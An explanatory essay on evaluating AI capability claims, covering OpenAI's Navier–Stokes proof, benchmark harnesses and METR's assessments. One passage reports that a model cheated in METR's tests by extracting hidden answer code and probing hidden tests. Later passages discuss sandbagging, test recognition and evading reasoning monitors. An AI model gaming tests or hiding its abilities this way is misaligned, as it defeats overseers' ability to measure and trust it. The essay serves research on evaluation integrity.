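OpenAI says its staff next gave different groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, so that some looked for a proof of smoothness and others for a breakdown. The staff also tried easier problems. According to OpenAI, nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours showing that the Euler equations can break down without any outside force.

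The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex to collect the best insights from each group and passed these on in new prompts. The group that succeeded, which had grown to about 10,000 agents, received such guidance. It reached its proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean.

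OpenAI contacted Buckmaster on 6 September and offered to publish at the same time. He and Alpöge published their own results the night before OpenAI announced its proof on 8 September. OpenAI first described the proof on a call with reporters. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, pointed out that the pair had released files anyone could check and OpenAI had not. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that OpenAI then posted a paper and its Lean files.

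Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* described the agents as working "largely autonomously". The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) noted that OpenAI's paper acknowledges that mathematicians and models worked together. Both descriptions of the model's share of the work fit OpenAI's account.

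OpenAI said its follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so its staff may not have contributed any step of the argument. But they chose the problems, noticed that the Euler result mattered and decided which ideas each group should see, as the head of a university research group would. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model can do research under direction and weaker evidence that it can direct itself. To measure the difference, somebody would have to rerun the effort without the guidance.

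Anders Hansen's team discovered that the Lean code and the paper contain different arguments, so the published files also leave some doubt about what the agents had found by 5 September.

### What could OpenAI have learned from Buckmaster?

In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had found out about the pair's progress and adopted the same method. Buckmaster had asked OpenAI when it sent its first prompt. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Buckmaster says he waited some time for a direct answer. OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent the prompt within the past few days, after news of his work had reached the company.

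He and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex, and his other question was whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer when he asked again about training. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

He also said that the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck had wanted to leave Alpöge off any joint paper because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations false and inflammatory, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*.

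The drafts could have helped if staff or agents read them, which OpenAI flatly denies, or if the model learned from them in training. OpenAI's statements about training changed. On 8 September, it called this unlikely but wrote that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products "helped improve our models". The next evening, it told The New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the last two months to have influenced the system, including through training, as Smithsonian Magazine reported.

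The second statement is much stronger but narrower. It covers two months of a collaboration that lasted almost a year, and it mentions Buckmaster's prompts but not Alpöge's. The two months include 15 August, so if the statement is true, the model can't have learned the breakthrough from Buckmaster's sessions. It could still have learned something from the earlier, slower months. Outsiders can't check either statement, because they can't see what OpenAI trained the model on.

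A rumour can help a laboratory reach the same result even if nobody leaks a draft. Willison compares this to computer security, where hearing that a program has a flaw may be enough for someone to find it with AI agents. A laboratory that hears somebody has solved Navier–Stokes learns that the problem may be worth millions of dollars of computing. If it also hears that the solution uses an outside force, it can narrow its search.

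According to Live Science, Sam Altman wrote on X, "We were curious if ours could do it too". He gave the source as "rumors on the internet". *A Modest Proposal*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, objected that its author could find no such rumours from 1 September and that OpenAI had not said when it connected them with Alpöge.

Bubeck said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem in a totally different way from the pair, but Howlett noted that its Navier–Stokes proof uses a similar method to theirs. There is an innocent explanation for the similarity, though the timing makes it look suspicious. The official wording of versions C and D includes an outside force, so agents working on those versions would naturally consider using one. They could also read a stored copy of the internet. The European Mathematical Society found the strategy closely related to one that Córdoba,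 Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested in papers that OpenAI cites.

A similar method is therefore weak evidence of copying, because it would be quite likely even if the model had learned nothing from the drafts. A peculiar mistake shared by the unpublished drafts and OpenAI's proof would be much stronger evidence. Buckmaster and Alpöge can look for one, since they have their own drafts and OpenAI's proof is now public.

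| Question | Who could settle it |
|---|---|
| Is the theorem correct, and does it match version C? | Anyone who can read and run the Lean files |
| How much does the proof owe to published papers? | Specialists who compare the texts |
| Does it share telling details with the private drafts? | Buckmaster and Alpöge |
| What did staff tell the agents, and when? | OpenAI, from its prompts and logs |
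| What had staff heard about the pair's method? | OpenAI, or whoever passed on the rumours |
| Did the drafts enter the training data? | OpenAI, from its training records |
| How many agents and tokens did the effort take? | OpenAI, from its logs |

OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of its prompts. The prompts could reveal whether staff had hinted at an outside force, but nothing about the training data. Buckmaster would also have to trust that the set was complete, unless OpenAI had kept records that it couldn't alter.

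On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a letter about the race to solve famous problems. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reported that they called the goals of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned". According to the Moldovan site Point.md's *Cei mai importanți matematicieni din lume*, they also complained that companies often announce solutions too hastily to leave time for identifying relevant earlier work. They did not settle who was right about the drafts.

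Terence Tao, one of the signatories, also worried that mathematicians would have less incentive to share unfinished work. If they stop, the next dispute will be harder to resolve, because there will be fewer dated public drafts to compare with a laboratory's proof.

There is much less doubt about the theorem than about how it was obtained. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check has given mathematicians confidence in the theorem. *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that some mathematicians are unhappy with it because OpenAI used an outside force designed to cause the breakdown, and they think the central question is whether a fluid can break down without one. Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed that it can in a 79-page paper on 20 November. Five days later, nobody outside the team had reported checking that their Lean statement matches the real problem, and the pair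 had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize for its own proof.

### How much computing power did it take?

Axios reported that OpenAI put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens the agents used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. Divided equally among 10,000 agents, those tokens come to 13 million each, roughly the length of a hundred novels.

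An effort on this scale can succeed even if each attempt is very unlikely to. If a single attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, then the chance of at least one success in 10,000 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, so their attempts were far from independent and this calculation is not a model of what happened. But it shows why outsiders can't infer one agent's ability from a swarm's result.

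Mathematics is unusually well suited to large numbers of attempts because the proof checker Lean can pick out a correct proof from thousands of wrong ones. If 10,000 agents each wrote a plan to save a failing bakery, its owner would have no similar way to find a good one.

None of this makes the proof less of an achievement, and a laboratory that could reliably produce such results by using enough computing would have something extraordinary. The amount of computing needed may also fall quickly. The Euler result took about 100 agents for 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes result would have taken 880,000 agent-hours, 176 times as many, if all 10,000 agents had worked on it for the full 88 hours, but they didn't. OpenAI reported that its October results took on average about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. These figures matter because a model that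 needs three hours is far more useful than one that needs a large group of agents, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word for them.

### The problems the model did not solve

OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems in an evaluation and published 372 groups of results from it in October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each group answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9.3% of the problems.

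A reader who saw only the manuscripts could not have worked out the model's success rate. The same 372 groups could have come from 400 problems, a rate of 93%, or from 40,000, a rate of 0.93%. At the higher rate, a mathematician could expect progress on almost any open problem she gave the model, while at the lower rate she could expect about a hundred failures before it helped her.

Even 9.3% is a rough figure. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI published the results it judged significant, so the model may have solved other problems that the company thought too minor to include. But OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of the groups, which is about 234, or 5.9% of the problems.

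The rate also depends on who chose the problems. In September, OpenAI had reported a best pass rate of almost 48% for its internal model on a different selection of open problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* presents a fixed collection of open problems as a "denominator" because it is difficult to tell from the best results alone how common such successes are.

OpenAI had disclosed less about the ten results it published from Astra in the summer. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them "a selection" but does not make clear how many other problems the model tried. OpenAI's estimate of roughly $2,000 in tokens, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, covers only the ten solutions.

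Willison complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how much it spent on problems it failed to solve. He took the figure to mean $2,000 per problem, but his complaint also holds for the correct figure of $2,000 for ten solutions, or $200 each. If the model had also failed on 990 other problems at the same cost per problem, OpenAI would have spent $200,000, or $20,000 per solution.

Willison also wanted to see the prompts. OpenAI had released the Lean proofs, a paper and a document in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from reasoning that the company kept private. He thought these materials provided a decent level of transparency. But the model wrote the reconstruction afterwards, and a reader can't tell whether it leaves out dead ends or a useful hint. People also helped the model turn its arguments into manuscripts, so a clear explanation in one of them may not be the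 model's own.

| Release | Problems attempted | Prompts | Computing power | Reasoning or method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's ten results, summer 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | About $2,000 in total for the solutions | A reconstruction by the model |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | All six open Millennium problems and some others | Described in outline, and offered to Buckmaster and Alpöge | About 130 billion output tokens | An account of how staff guided the agents |
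| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | About 4,000 | Not disclosed | An average and other estimates | Abridged summaries for 10 of the 372 groups |

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, those papers were produced without most of the kind of guidance that the Navier–Stokes agents received. OpenAI made exceptions to its standard procedure, including for its result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and people edited that paper for readability.

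According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT advised treating any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt "as unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. The missing prompts make his caution more reasonable, because even a single prompt could give away much of the solution, such as "Prove this conjecture by adapting the method in section 4 of the attached paper".

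Mathematicians would also learn more from the failures themselves than from the number of them. If they could see which of the other 3,600 or so problems the model failed to solve, they might find that it does well in combinatorics and badly in geometry, or that it fails whenever it has to invent a new concept. This would help them judge how general the model is. Tao has complained that AI companies rarely disclose failed approaches, which he values because dead ends often lead to later breakthroughs.

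### Attempts to set better rules

Mathematicians have tried to close some of these gaps by setting the problems themselves. According to *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026), eleven mathematicians took ten research problems from their own unpublished work for the first round of First Proof in February 2026. Everyone knew in advance that there would be ten problems, both in the first round and in June.

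With First Proof, a laboratory can't quietly drop the problems its model fails. But ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that solves only a quarter of such problems would still get at least five out of ten about 8% of the time. If a laboratory runs its own model and sends back the answers, the graders also can't tell how much its staff helped or how much computing it used.

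The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, also provides new problems and experienced graders. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores of 35 points out of 42. The contest's official coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, while three former medallists chosen by OpenAI marked OpenAI's. The official marks are better evidence because the company didn't choose the graders, but both models' solutions are public and anyone can mark them again. The organisers cautioned that they couldn't confirm how much computing the companies had used or whether any people had helped. Nobody had supervised the models the way students are supervised during the contest, in a room without phones.

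The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) is a broader attempt to set standards. It grew out of a workshop in Leiden, the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Portegies, one of the mathematicians involved, told Scientific American that commercial interest now often drives work on such proofs "behind closed doors".

According to the University of Edinburgh's summary, the signatories want companies that use AI in mathematics to follow the same standards as academic researchers. They also warned policymakers that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, The Next Web reported. When OpenAI published Astra's ten results, it expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people with such concerns, including the signatories, and agreed that credit should be honest, according to Science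 Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*. But the declaration gives nobody a right to inspect a company's records, and readers can't detect an uncited conversation the way they can detect a missing citation to published work.

OpenAI next tried to reassure mathematicians with a post dated 21 September, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. In it, the company introduced AGMAI, the independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study, and announced that its model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It didn't identify the problems, so outsiders had nothing to check for two weeks, and some mathematicians complained.

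AGMAI urged AI companies to publish mathematical results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them, and not to use them as marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI partly followed this advice in October, disclosing the number of problems and the average computing power, but not the prompts, the model's name or the computing power for each problem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company was publishing on GitHub while it looked for a repository run by the mathematical community.

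Engadget described the breakthroughs as "confirmed" by the AGMAI panel, while International Business Times reported that the panel had not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, because the panel's job was to advise on how to release the results, and it could hardly have checked 722 manuscripts in a few weeks.

Even if OpenAI followed all of AGMAI's advice, it would still be writing its own account of what its model did. Published prompts would make that account much easier to test. Someone with access to the model could pick 100 of the 4,000 problems at random, rerun the original prompts and count the successes. If the true rate is 9.3%, the count should usually fall between 4 and 15. The test would have to use the model version from the original evaluation, because a later version might have been trained on the published solutions.

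## Can evaluators test an unreleased model in a way others can trust?

An outsider would need access to the model to rerun OpenAI's prompts. Laboratories sometimes allow this before release, but the public can't repeat the evaluator's test unless the laboratory releases the model. Until then, readers have to judge the result by how the evaluator got it.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose a laboratory invites an accountant to test whether its unreleased model can keep a company's books. She needs a held-out test, meaning questions and answers the laboratory hasn't seen, because the model might otherwise have learned the answers in training. She can safely use each question only once, since the laboratory's servers receive everything she sends. ARC Prize calls one of its puzzle sets "semi-private" for this reason.

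The evaluator also needs to know which version of the model is answering, because the laboratory may keep training it after she leaves. She has to publish her harness and budget, because a model with a spreadsheet program and ten attempts at each question will usually beat the same model without them. Two honest evaluators could therefore report very different scores.

Evaluators can't learn much about how a model handles a week-long task from ten minutes of access. They may need a version without the safeguards that make the model refuse some requests, and they should be able to read its reasoning to see whether it worked out an answer or found it in a file they forgot to hide.

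Finally, the evaluator must be free to publish. If the laboratory can block bad results, readers who see a good one can't tell how many bad ones it blocked. The evaluator should also disclose who paid them, so that readers can allow for the temptation to please a client, which disclosure doesn't remove.

### The o3 preview and FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI gave ARC Prize access to a preview of its reasoning model o3. ARC Prize tested it on 100 semi-private puzzles from its original test, ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The preview scored 75.7% within the foundation's $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had scored about 5%.

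OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again. It scored 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the preview tested in December, tuned for use in products and run with less computing power. OpenAI had also trained the preview, but not the released model, on some of ARC Prize's public practice puzzles. The December score was accurate for the preview, but customers never got that model.

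OpenAI also announced in December that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. No other model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI built the test from new problems whose statements and solutions had not circulated online, according to systems-analysis.ru. But OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding, which Epoch AI first acknowledged in a revision of its paper on the day of the o3 announcement.

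Epoch AI later said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement sooner, and that it should have pushed harder to be open with contributors. OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke it, but outsiders couldn't check.

When Epoch AI ran its own test of the released o3, the model scored about 10%. Epoch AI and OpenAI used different model versions, harnesses and sets of problems, and OpenAI may have used more computing power. Any of these could explain much of the gap, so the lower score isn't proof of cheating.

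Both testers changed their practice. ARC Prize lists the preview separately from the released o3, and it now publishes its testing code and policy. Epoch AI began disclosing OpenAI's access alongside its FrontierMath results and withheld the solutions to some problems from the company. It has since built a test from problems nobody had solved when it chose them, so there were no answers to leak.

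### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, its set of games without instructions. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's internal reasoning state from one request to the next and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue it. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

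| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. As The Next Web pointed out, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

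OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, solved all six levels when OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and use compaction.

OpenAI has a point, because a person playing a game doesn't forget her train of thought after every move, and neither setting gives the model any hints about the games. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and a common harness is the only fair way to compare companies. The 99.9% score shows what Astra can do at its best, while 62.7% is the score to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since both used the Standard harness. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score with labels.

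The comparison with people is also fairly demanding. About 500 members of the public played the games, and for each level ARC Prize took the median number of actions among those who finished it, so people who got stuck don't lower the standard. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*, stressed that OpenAI did not administer the test. That makes the score much more trustworthy, but it still only measures performance on these games.

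### Two problems out of 68

Epoch AI's new test, FrontierMath Erdős, is closer to the work laboratories have been announcing. Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures from his website of Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean to solve it.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access, but they could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

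Two successes in 68 is 2.9%, but the sample is small. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly *k* successes is C(68, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(68 − *k*), where C(68, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* conjectures from 68. An exact 95% interval excludes any *p* that would make a result at least this high, or at least this low, less than 2.5% likely:

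- At *p* = 0.36%, the chance of two or more successes is 2.5%.
- At *p* = 10.2%, the chance of two or fewer successes is 2.5%.

The interval therefore runs from about 0.4% to 10%. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, which is $300 divided by 3%. It would be about $83,000 at the 0.4% end of the interval and $2,900 at the 10% end.

Even this interval may be too narrow, because the attempts aren't fully independent. Seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, a type of number set, so one new idea might solve several of them. Bloom also chose the problems by taste rather than at random, so the interval doesn't apply to open problems in general.

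The models that scored 0% might not be much worse than Astra, because the exact 95% confidence interval for 0 out of 68 is 0% to 5.3%, which overlaps with Astra's. But Epoch AI later ran Astra again on the two conjectures it had solved. Counting the original run, Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and the other in all four, so its success on those two was not luck.

Epoch AI also made a budgeting mistake, which it disclosed. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices yet, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that ran to the limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and threw out a third solution, a disproof that had cost $405. The correction isn't perfect, because Astra had planned its work around the wrong budget. Epoch AI could recalculate the costs only because it had recorded how many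 tokens each attempt used.

With larger budgets and other settings, Astra solved five of the 68 problems in at least one attempt. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Another 172 attempts on other problems in the set all failed.

The score may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model has to find an argument and then translate it into Lean. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof used.

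By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October, produced by a model that was still unreleased. The 17 solutions don't give a comparable success rate, since nobody outside OpenAI knows the budget or the number of attempts. But they illustrate that evaluators can test only the model a laboratory gives them, which may not be its best.

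### How long a task can a model finish?

METR tries to measure ability across tasks of very different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks (2025)* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that can be written as

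*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *P* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the horizon, and *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half. With *k* = 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to three hours. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably do a day's work unsupervised.

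An evaluation's results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed.

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol had a worse problem, because the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR (2026) scored the same runs in three ways.

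| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

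None of these choices is obviously right. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown whether it can do the task. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which METR needed most. METR's usual method gives 11.3 hours, but METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

It concluded anyway that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, relying on scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That was reasonable for an ordinary new model, but it would be a poor way to check a claim of AGI, because the lab would be claiming that its model had broken the trend.

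On 20 November, METR published a new version of its test that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But METR estimated how long people would take on the longest tasks, which is less reliable than timing them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure". Its evidence is also about public models, so it doesn't show what the laboratories have in private.

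The models did less well on open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If these results hold up, success on tasks that a computer can mark is a weak guide to success on tasks that need judgement.

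### What evaluators can publish

METR's three recent arrangements with laboratories gave it different access and different freedom.

| Subject | What METR could see or use | What the laboratory could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning | OpenAI had to review and approve it |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | The model for 10 business days | Anthropic could review and edit it |
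| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews over 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information |

METR said it had not changed its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol in response to OpenAI's review, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on such information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

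METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks and asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR was not paid, so it had no fee at stake. But it had only ten business days, which is short for testing a model on work that takes a person weeks, especially if the evaluator has to investigate suspicious successes.

The November assessment is the best recent example of what an evaluator can learn about unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR received data on three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed about 80% of the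 speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

The public can't retrace most of the reasoning behind that 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster.

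His argument is serious because a recipe for faster AI research could be dangerous to publish. But it would apply even more strongly to AGI, so an evaluator who confirmed an AGI claim might have to withhold the best evidence for it. METR's report is strong evidence that Anthropic has unreleased models that score higher than its public ones. It is weaker evidence of how capable those models are, because METR relied heavily on Anthropic's scores and on staff estimates of their own productivity.

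### Why a high score doesn't prove generality

All these tests cover a narrow range of work, so high scores on them may not carry over to ordinary jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included the two top models on Epoch's capabilities index, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One research group's tasks are also a narrow sample, but the result is a reason not to infer general competence from a high index score.

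Naam makes a broader version of this objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests, and that the difference is growing. Real jobs have vague instructions and no automatic scoring, so he is probably right that benchmark horizons overstate what the models can do in real work. The size of the difference is harder to establish because staff may give a better model harder work, and its success rate could then stay flat while its ability improves.

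Many tests have also become too easy to distinguish between strong models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, which leaves a more capable model almost no room to score higher. Evaluators can write harder questions, but the hardest take people months, so a test can include only a few. If a test has four month-long tasks and a model completes two, the exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 93%.

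Small differences in test conditions can also affect comparisons between models. OpenAI claimed a 5.5-point lead for GPT-6.2 Astra over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK noted that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113. The nine missing tasks make up 7.4% of the test, so including them could change the lead by several points.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. Test questions often give themselves away through details such as unusually neat instructions or a company with no history. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, or deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. Thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

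Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test, could make a dangerous system look safe, but it could not make a weak one look like AGI. If a model failed the accountant's test on purpose, she would wrongly reject a true claim of AGI. She would accept a false claim only if something else fooled her, such as leaked answers, secret human help or cheating of the kind METR found.

Evaluators can look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by comparing results on obvious tests with results on ordinary work, by training the model briefly on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps suspiciously, or by reading its reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. OpenAI's answers to a checklist added to METR's confidence. These methods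 work less well if a model can keep its intentions out of its written reasoning. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that an ordinary pre-release test can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to a laboratory's internal systems.

### What a broader trial would look like

A convincing trial would give the model real tasks from many occupations and compare its work with that of professionals. OpenAI's GDPval already does part of this. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared the models' answers with human ones without knowing which was which. IBTimes UK reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal follow-up. But OpenAI designed that test and reported the result itself, so it can't replace an outside trial.

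An independent group could draw 50 occupations at random, giving more weight to those with higher total wages, and collect ten recent tasks from each. Each of the 500 tasks would take a professional about a day. The group would add 40 projects that take about a month, such as auditing a charity or planning a factory's maintenance. It would agree the pass mark with the laboratory beforehand and keep the tasks secret until the trial began.

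Two professionals would do each job separately, with the same files and tools as the model. Three judges would then see all the answers in random order. Comparing the two human answers would show how much the judges disagree about competent work, so nobody mistakes that for a difference between people and AI. The judges should also guess which answer came from the model, because the trial isn't really blind if they usually guess right.

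The judges would need a rule for serious mistakes, because a bookkeeper who does nine jobs well and invents an invoice in the tenth isn't a good bookkeeper. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal tasks, gives no credit on its main measure for work that contains a material factual error, and this trial could do the same.

ARC Prize paid its game players $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Professionals doing a month's work would cost far more. The following estimate assumes $100 an hour for both the professionals and the judges.

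| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the one-day jobs | 500 × 10 hours | $500,000 |
| Professionals' answers | 500 × 2 people × 8 hours | $800,000 |
| Judging | 500 × 3 judges × 2 hours | $300,000 |
| Month-long projects, including preparation and judging | 40 × 390 hours | $1,560,000 |
| Running the model | 500 × $300 + 40 × $5,000 | $350,000 |
| Organisers | 15 people × 6 months × $15,000 | $1,350,000 |
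| Total | | $4,860,000 |

That is less than the $6.5 million that the tokens for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would have cost at Astra's public prices. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than time. Preparing the jobs and collecting the professionals' answers might take four months, and running the model and judging its work another two. The group could finish the first four months of work before any laboratory made a claim, but the remaining two months would still be more than twice as long as the 27 days between OpenAI's first official statement about Astra's internal tests and the start of Astra's release.

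With 500 independent jobs, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. Jobs from the same occupation tend to be similar, which might widen the margin to about 6 points. Results for any single occupation would be much less precise. If the model beat the professionals in all ten bookkeeping jobs, its true success rate in bookkeeping could still be as low as 69%.

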